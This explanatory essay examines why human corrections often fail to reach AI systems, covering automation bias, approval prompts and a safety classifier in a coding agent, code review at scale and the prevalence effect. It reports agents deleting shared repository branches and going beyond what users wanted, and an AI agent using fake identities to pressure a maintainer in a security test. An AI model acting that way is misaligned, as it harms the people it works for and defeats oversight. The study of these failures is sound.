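# Deferential overseers and the loss of error-correcting feedback to AI systems

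## How human criticism reaches an AI system and where it gets lost

AI systems improve partly because people point out their mistakes. A user objects to an answer, a programmer rejects a proposed change, a doctor rewrites a report that a machine drafted, or a paid annotator marks a response as false. Error-correcting feedback is any human signal to an AI system, or to those who train it, that an output was wrong. This feedback depends on people checking outputs, which they often don't do. Since the 1990s, researchers have documented how readily overseers accept what an automated system gives them, first in aviation and later in medicine and computing. Deference means accepting an output because the system produced it, without an independent check.

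Many people missed a mistake by a Google medical model before anyone objected. In May 2024, Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of AI models for medicine, in a research paper and a blog post. Both showed a brain scan on which the model had found something that radiologists had missed, an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood). The brain has no "basilar ganglia". The basal ganglia help with movement and learning, the basilar artery supplies the brainstem, and doctors typically treat strokes in the two very differently. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), neither the paper's more than 50 authors nor the medical professionals who reviewed it before publication caught the term.

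Bryan Moore, a neurologist, read the Med-Gemini paper after its release and noticed that it said "basilar" instead of "basal". He told Google on LinkedIn and contacted the authors. Google corrected the word in its blog post without acknowledging the change, and its employees told Moore that it was a typo. After Moore complained in public, Google restored the original wording and added a caption to explain that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription which Med-Gemini had learned from its training data. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article, more than a year after the launch.

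If the caption is right, the error comes from the training data, and fixing it would require changing that data or training the model further. Google's spokesperson said the company continually works on its models but named no change that resulted from Moore's message. The correction reached a web page, but whether it reached Med-Gemini is not public.

### The five steps

For a correction to reach a system, someone has to look at the output, notice the error and say so. Somebody then has to record the objection where it will last, and the system or its trainers have to use it. Each step only matters if the ones before it happened, so the chance that an error leads to a correction is a product:

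P(correction) = P(look) × P(notice | look) × P(voice | notice) × P(record | voice) × P(use | record)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. The values for the first four steps are invented but ordinary.

| Step | Share that gets through | Errors still on their way to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks | 80% | 40 of 50 |
| They notice | 50% | 20 |
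| They say so | 60% | 12 |
| Someone records it | 50% | 6 |

Corrections for only six of the 50 errors (12%) remain, and nobody has used any of them yet. A developer who finds six complaints in the log for 1,000 outputs may well conclude that the system errs 0.6% of the time, when its actual error rate is 5%.

Because the shares multiply, having a person see every output instead of 80% of them would raise the number of corrections only from six to seven and a half. Recording every objection that people already voice would raise it to twelve, and that may require only better software.

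The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong, here 20 of 50, or 40%. Undercorrection is accepting a wrong output, and its rate is one minus the catch rate, here 60%. The catch rate covers only the first two steps, so it doesn't show that reviewers noticed eight errors without mentioning them and mentioned six others to no lasting effect.

### Which objections change what

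A user's objection in a conversation becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next answer, so it can change that answer at once. It affects answers to other users only if the developer keeps the conversation and later trains on it. Objections can also lead a model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that models' accuracy dropped when a follow-up message challenged their answers.

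Edits and rejections correct the current piece of work. A radiologist who changes "basilar" to "basal" in a draft report protects that patient, but the model may well repeat the error if the hospital's software does not send the edit back to the developer. Google's first, silent change to its blog post was the same kind of correction.

A thumbs-down or an annotator's label affects later models rather than the current answer, mainly through preference training, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an effective way to teach beneficial behaviour, but warns that too much optimisation for approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic, meaning that it pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. A deferential rater can do lasting damage by rating a wrong output highly, because the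 next model then learns to imitate it.

Incident reports take the least direct route, through a company, a public database or a regulator. The Med-Gemini error is recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* and in the OECD's *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain Structure in Medical Paper* (2025), whose summary is labelled "AI generated". Such entries inform other people but don't change the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now covers the reporting of serious incidents, and California's SB 53 also sets requirements for incident reporting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is too early to assess the effects of these rules in detail.

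### What a model can correct on its own

Outside criticism would matter less if models could find their own mistakes. Researchers therefore distinguish intrinsic feedback, which a model generates from what it already has, from extrinsic feedback. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) lists outside knowledge sources, tools and evaluation metrics as sources of extrinsic feedback. Human objections are also extrinsic.

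The best-known pessimistic result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, reviewed their own answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The models could not judge which of their answers were right, so they changed correct answers to wrong ones.

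The researchers also ran the procedure with the answer key, which they used only to stop the review once the model had the right answer. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on the arithmetic, and GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the commonsense questions. The key supplied only the verdict "right" or "wrong", which a human reviewer can also supply. Similarly, Tyen and colleagues found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) that models could not find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once they were given its location.

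Newer models are better at correcting themselves, on some tasks much better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a second pass at their own answers on six benchmarks. Pooled across the models, scores rose on all six. The gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, where a solution is hard to find and easy to check. On these puzzles, the second pass removed 65.66% of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. Gains were less consistent on other benchmarks. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell by half a point. Across BBEH's sub-tasks, gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), although other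 language models rated how easy they were to check.

Some failures have more to do with training than with knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake either into the user's message or into the model's own half-finished answer and kept everything else identical. He then defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message)

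A score of zero means that the model recovers equally well from errors in the user's message and identical errors in its own answer, and a score of one means that it never recovers from its own errors. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. For every 100 user errors these models recovered from, they recovered from about 35 identical errors of their own, on average.

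Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use to fine-tune these models. The median example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no "wait", "however" or similar sign of a change of mind. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors with their corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

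That is encouraging, but Tsui had inserted those mistakes himself. He also took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as though they came from the user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have missed many of the others because they lacked the relevant knowledge, though his test cannot settle this. Either way, roughly nine in ten of these errors would need some other outside input to be corrected.

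### Tests, tools and other models as critics

The check on an AI system's output need not come from a person. In software, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, one program can verify another's output, errors surface quickly, and the results are well suited to training. Legal work is harder to check because a qualified practitioner has to assess it. Long-range planning is harder still because there is no answer key and early errors compound.

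Even where a test exists, it covers only what its writer thought of. Checking the text against a list of anatomical terms would have caught "basilar ganglia", but it would not have shown whether the patient had had a stroke.

A second model can serve as critic, but it has limits too. Huang and colleagues had copies of one model debate arithmetic problems and compared this with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and the vote 88.2%. The models dated from 2023, and a stronger or differently trained critic may add more. But a model that reviews can also defer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that audit code for security flaws rely too much on the assurances of their analysis tool, and tests remedies that psychologists devised for people on these models.

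Machines can take over much of the work of noticing errors in tasks where a right answer is easy to verify, but correction in other tasks still depends on a person.

### Automation bias

Research on how such people fail began with pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could wrongly trust the automation. They used the term automation bias for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". More broadly, the term means the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. This tendency produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

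In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in a simplified flight task. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

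Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, so they caught about 35%, although the evidence was in plain view. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith does not explain this. Asked afterwards, they estimated that it was about 81% reliable at notifying them of events, when the actual figure was 94%. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Automation can raise overall accuracy while leaving people much less able to catch the mistakes it makes.

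Tiredness alone does not explain the misses either, because the students without the aid sat through the same eight trials and missed almost nothing. Attention to monotonous monitoring fades over time whether or not people have an aid, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Separately, people detect fewer errors when errors are rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, later reviewed this research together with work on complacency (slack monitoring of an automated process), which others had mostly treated as a separate subject. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Most people who review AI output also have other work to do.

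More reliable automation may make these errors more common. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made significantly more of them with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, gave The Verge an everyday example, software that turns a doctor's shorthand into plain instructions for the patient. The software gets it right again and again, and "you do that enough times, you stop reading the patient part."

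These problems persist with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated, and that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when correcting them took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI. The effect of effort matters for the five steps because people may check or object less merely to save a few clicks. The report's list of remedies includes greater personal accountability and "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests its staff for over-reliance.

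Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the output. Awareness seems a weak safeguard, since Skitka's students had heard in advance that the aid would sometimes be wrong and still followed, on average, two thirds of its wrong instructions.

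### Rejecting sound advice

People also err by trusting automated systems too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after experiments in which people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Such distrust can do as much harm as deference. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

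Kahn and colleagues measured both failures in one task. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point in 2025 with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, surveyed in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The public rejected right advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%.

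Those figures are shares of all the trials in question, whether the advice was right or wrong. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates of following it were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. This procedure, a form of cognitive forcing, makes people judge for themselves first and probably lowered the rates. The 45% also includes people who kept their first answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the machine.

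The design does follow a standard measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes it as counting the cases in which wrong system output overrides an initially correct human judgement. The measure catches only errors of commission, since an omission leaves no advice to follow. Despite these caveats, the contrast between the two groups holds. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public but resisted right advice just as much, so whatever protected them from following wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice.

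Overcorrection, the rejection or change of an output that was right, can easily outnumber useful objections because far more outputs are right than wrong. In the earlier example, the reviewers look at 80% of the 1,000 outputs, including 760 of the 950 right ones. Suppose they misjudge 5% of those 760, raising 38 false alarms alongside their 20 real catches. If they reject everything they judge to be wrong, their override rate, the share of all outputs that they reject or change, is 5.8%. A manager might take this for a sign of careful review because it is close to the true error rate of 5%, even though about two thirds of the rejections would be mistakes.

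## Approval prompts and code review in AI-assisted programming

Programmers who work with AI can correct it mainly by stopping it before it acts and by reviewing its code before that code becomes part of the product. Both checks work only if programmers look closely, and they often don't because they face so many of them.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its original default setting, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code prompts the user to approve or refuse each command or file change before it happens. A refusal corrects the agent at once, because the command doesn't run and the agent has to find another way, but an approval can allow real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of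 work) from a shared code repository. Another tried to restructure a live database.

Users accepted 93% of approval prompts when Anthropic wrote that post. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

### What a high approval rate can mean

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch dangerous commands. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and ten of the commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the requests, a reviewer who catches half of the dangerous ones would approve 99.5%, and someone who never reads a prompt would approve 100%. Real users approve a smaller share than the perfect reviewer in this example, probably because they also refuse harmless commands when the agent is working on the wrong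 thing.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic infers that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since plans come up less often and involve choices that programmers have opinions about. But plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that nobody checked in advance because no prompt appeared. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly.

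Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic planted one in each session of a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%.

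Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the vigilance decrement, although testers who got through that many prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the prevalence effect may also have lowered the catch rate.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own code may do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. Even so, the true figure would have to be far higher than 13.6% for this to be a dependable safeguard.

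### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

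The two trends are compatible. A user who approves every command by hand can object at the prompt and has little reason to interrupt. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to object before the agent finishes. Someone who approves everything automatically may therefore still be watching and correcting the agent.

There are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Every new user started with the prompts on, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people turning off prompts they never wanted. Users who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

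Users interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. We don't know how many turns needed a correction, so the interruption rate doesn't measure the share of errors that users catch.

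Fewer objections can also mean that the AI's work has fewer problems. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic responded to users clicking through approval prompts by giving most of these decisions to a classifier, which is itself a language model. In auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026, the classifier decides whether to allow or block any action that could do real harm. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries something safer. The agent still gets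 corrections this way, but most come from the classifier rather than the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands that the testers had seen, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so the human check would have added about 0.6 percentage points.

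The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and an earlier version of the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Only the user would know whether they had agreed. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully.

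Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment's result. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

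The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode also produced about 25% more pull requests, which someone has to review.

### Pull requests and their reviewers

Someone can still check the code an agent produced even if nobody looked at the commands it ran. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it. Merging a pull request adds its changes to the shared code. A revert is a later change that undoes a merged one, typically because it broke something.

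Code review used to be much slower. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), Michael Fagan introduced formal inspections in 1976, with assigned roles, a preparation stage and a meeting. He reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. Programmers later replaced the meetings with quicker comments by email and then on websites such as GitHub, partly because studies found that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone.

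A comment on a pull request is error-correcting feedback. If an agent wrote the code, it can use the comment to revise the next version. An approval without a comment gives the agent no correction, although the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI affects code review. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

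The company reached the target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attributed only part of that rise to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and arrived at a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as created by AI.

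Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

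For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Of these, the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. Reviewers were therefore giving more feedback, but it was spread over three times as many changes. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout this period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

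Reviewers seem to have been at least as careful with AI-written changes as with others, but they had too many changes of every kind to review, so too much trust in AI is not the obvious explanation. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review, and after June 2025 they drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

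### Minutes per change

Simple arithmetic shows how tight this gets. The time available for each change that people review is

minutes per reviewed change = 60 × reviewer hours ÷ (number of changes × share reviewed)

The first row of the table is an invented starting point. The second doubles output and keeps reviewer hours the same. The last two use the company's growth and assume that each reviewer spends as many hours on reviews as before, which He and colleagues did not measure.

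| Situation | Changes per week | Reviewer hours | Share people review | Minutes per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 89 | 89% | 30 |
| Output doubles, hours don't | 400 | 89 | 89% | 15 |
| Company's growth, same share reviewed | 620 | 133.5 | 89% | 14.5 |
| Company's growth, lower share reviewed | 620 | 133.5 | 68% | 19 |

If the company let almost a third of all changes through without human review, reviewers would have four and a half more minutes for each of the rest. To get back to half an hour per review, the company could review only 43% of them.

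The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If reviewed pull requests were of typical size, reviewers' time per line would fall from about 51 seconds to about 19. Some reviewers probably compensated by working longer hours or using AI to understand code faster. Those who did nothing of that kind could only read faster or skip parts.

A backlog of reviews also adds pressure. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took at least about 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review rather than by reviewing faster. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

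### Two readings of a flat revert rate

Developers merged roughly the same share of pull requests, and the share that were reverts declined slightly. If careless review had let much more bad code into the product, developers should have had to undo more of it.

Code quality may not have fallen. The AI tools may write good enough code, and automated reviewers and tests may catch much of what people used to catch. The researchers also found that in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository, which supports this explanation. Much of the human review that disappeared may never have found many errors. Even before the surge, more than half of the human-reviewed pull requests received no written comment.

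But someone has to notice an error before anyone can revert it. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 changes have a serious defect. Reviewers catch 50, and developers later discover and revert 20 of the 50 that got through. Now suppose hurried reviewers catch only 25, so 75 get through. Because fewer people have read the code, developers again discover and revert only 20. The revert rate is about 2% in both cases, but the number of undiscovered defects rises from 30 to 55.

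Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier level, all pull requests to 1.8 times, and reverts to 1.4 times, so reverts didn't rise as a share of pull requests. The extra fixes could mean that AI code has more bugs or, equally, that developers finally had time to fix old ones. He and colleagues couldn't check because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. AI tools also write more uniform titles, which makes their bug fixes easier to count.

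The evidence makes a sudden drop in quality unlikely, and the researchers claim no more than that. Errors could still be building up slowly without anyone finding them. Records of outages and customer complaints would help show whether this is happening, as would putting known mistakes into the code and counting how many of them reviewers catch.

### Reviews of AI-written code elsewhere

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub, in projects with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark). They found that 61% received no review, and 59% of the rest had only AI reviewers. People therefore took part in reviewing just 16% of all the pull requests.

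In the projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, so the level of human participation does not by itself indicate deference to AI either. The kind of comment differed more. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues contrast such steering with standalone evaluation, but a command can still contain a correction, which reaches the system immediately. Their category of ordinary human review, however, includes comments as thin as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so even a human comment does not prove that someone read the code.

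*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reaches a similar result for public code from 224 organisations that build AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, a share that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it.

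Some reviewers seem to work harder on AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. However, people who say they distrust a system don't always check it closely, as Skitka's students showed.

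### How many defects people find

All these studies count reviews, comments or opinions. Counting the defects that reviewers miss is harder because someone has to know about the defects first. Few published studies report what share of defects people catch when they review AI-written pull requests.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 917 students an AI assistant and deliberately inserted bugs into some of its code. Most of the bugs were small changes of the kind that programmers make by accident. Students succeeded in 89.57% of 2,636 sessions. This is encouraging, but it is the success rate for whole sessions, not the share of bugs that students found. Students solving a set problem also have a much clearer goal than a programmer skimming a colleague's pull request.

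Another experiment tested whether AI can help people review code. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (2026), expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones. The AI reviews didn't save them time or make them more confident, but did redirect their attention. An automated list of small problems may well draw reviewers towards those problems and away from whatever the list leaves out, which would cause errors of omission.

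### AI reviewers as substitutes

At He and colleagues' company, AI took over much of the code review that people had done, but the study did not measure how many defects the AI reviewers found. Tests elsewhere suggest that detection depends heavily on the type of defect. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models reviewed small sets of functions with known bugs. The models did well on bugs that any experienced reviewer would recognise, but when code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One such function called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flight hours and the number of flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. The code runs without errors, so a reviewer has to know the rule to see the mistake. Each set had only five functions, so the percentages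 are very rough, but an engineer from the field might catch the errors that the models miss.

An AI reviewer can also find a defect and approve the code anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family on plausible but wrong patches. The Haiku model at its high effort setting accepted 28 of the wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews its written feedback had named the defect. It may have judged that the task didn't require the behaviour. A company that merges code based only on the verdict would lose those 16 corrections, but it could still use them if it had a person or another agent read the comments.

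### A maintainer who refused

Human reviewers sometimes hold out under considerable pressure. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an AI agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project, the person who decides what goes into it, to accept a change. The maintainer refused. One case can't show how often reviewers catch bad changes, but a maintainer who is responsible for the whole project has more reason to look closely than a paid tester working in someone else's code or an engineer with twice as many reviews as last year.

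## Rare errors in baggage screening, and planted errors as a test of reviewers

Airport screeners have even more reason than software maintainers to look closely, since a missed bomb could kill everyone on a plane. But almost every bag is harmless, and people are bad at finding things that are rarely there. Reviewers of an AI system that is nearly always right have the same problem.

### Missing what rarely appears

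In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers whether cluttered pictures contained a tool. The pictures were made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, which roughly imitated a baggage X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses at low prevalence (the share of pictures that contain a target) is called the prevalence effect.

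In a second experiment, Wolfe and colleagues used several kinds of target and found that the common ones did not keep people alert to the rare ones. People missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of the pictures, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%.

Data from the game Airport Scanner show the same pattern on a larger scale. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 kinds of banned item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rare items, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. This suggests that people reviewing an AI system that mostly makes typos could stay alert to typos but miss the occasional invented statistic.

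Training and experience don't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice, as many as 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. This may be partly because people look harder when they know they are in a study.

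Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found the effect in US airport staff too (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). The screeners worked through several sets of images, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They were better at finding the objects in that set. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement lasted into the final set, when banned objects were rare again.

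### A higher threshold for raising the alarm

The usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates this threshold (the criterion, c) from how well people can tell targets from harmless objects (sensitivity, d′):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

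The hit rate is the share of targets that people report. When the targets are AI errors, this is the catch rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that people report as targets. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means people want more evidence before they report a target.

Suppose sensitivity is 3 (an invented value) at both prevalences in the tool experiment. A miss rate of 7% then corresponds to a threshold (c) of 0.02 and false alarms on 6.4% of harmless pictures. A miss rate of 30% corresponds to a c of 0.98 and false alarms on 0.7%. The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a target.

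| Threshold | Missed targets | False alarms | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to common targets | 0.7 | 63 | 64 |
| Suited to rare targets | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The stricter threshold results in far fewer mistakes overall, so people who adopt it aren't necessarily lazy. It avoids about 25 needless searches for each additional target missed. That tradeoff is reasonable when the target is a bottle of water but terrible when it is a bomb.

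*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because less precise studies reported more extreme effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use.

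A stricter threshold may not be the only cause. People who expect to find nothing may also stop searching sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses happen because people press "no target" so often that they start pressing it too soon out of habit. This seems similar to clicking through approval prompts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people's thoughts drift from the task more often when targets are rare.

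Slowing people down doesn't solve the problem, so hasty answers can't explain all of it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to remove the effect: making people wait before answering, showing them half of the objects at a time, and using an eye tracker to tell them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at.

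### What happens when an AI system improves

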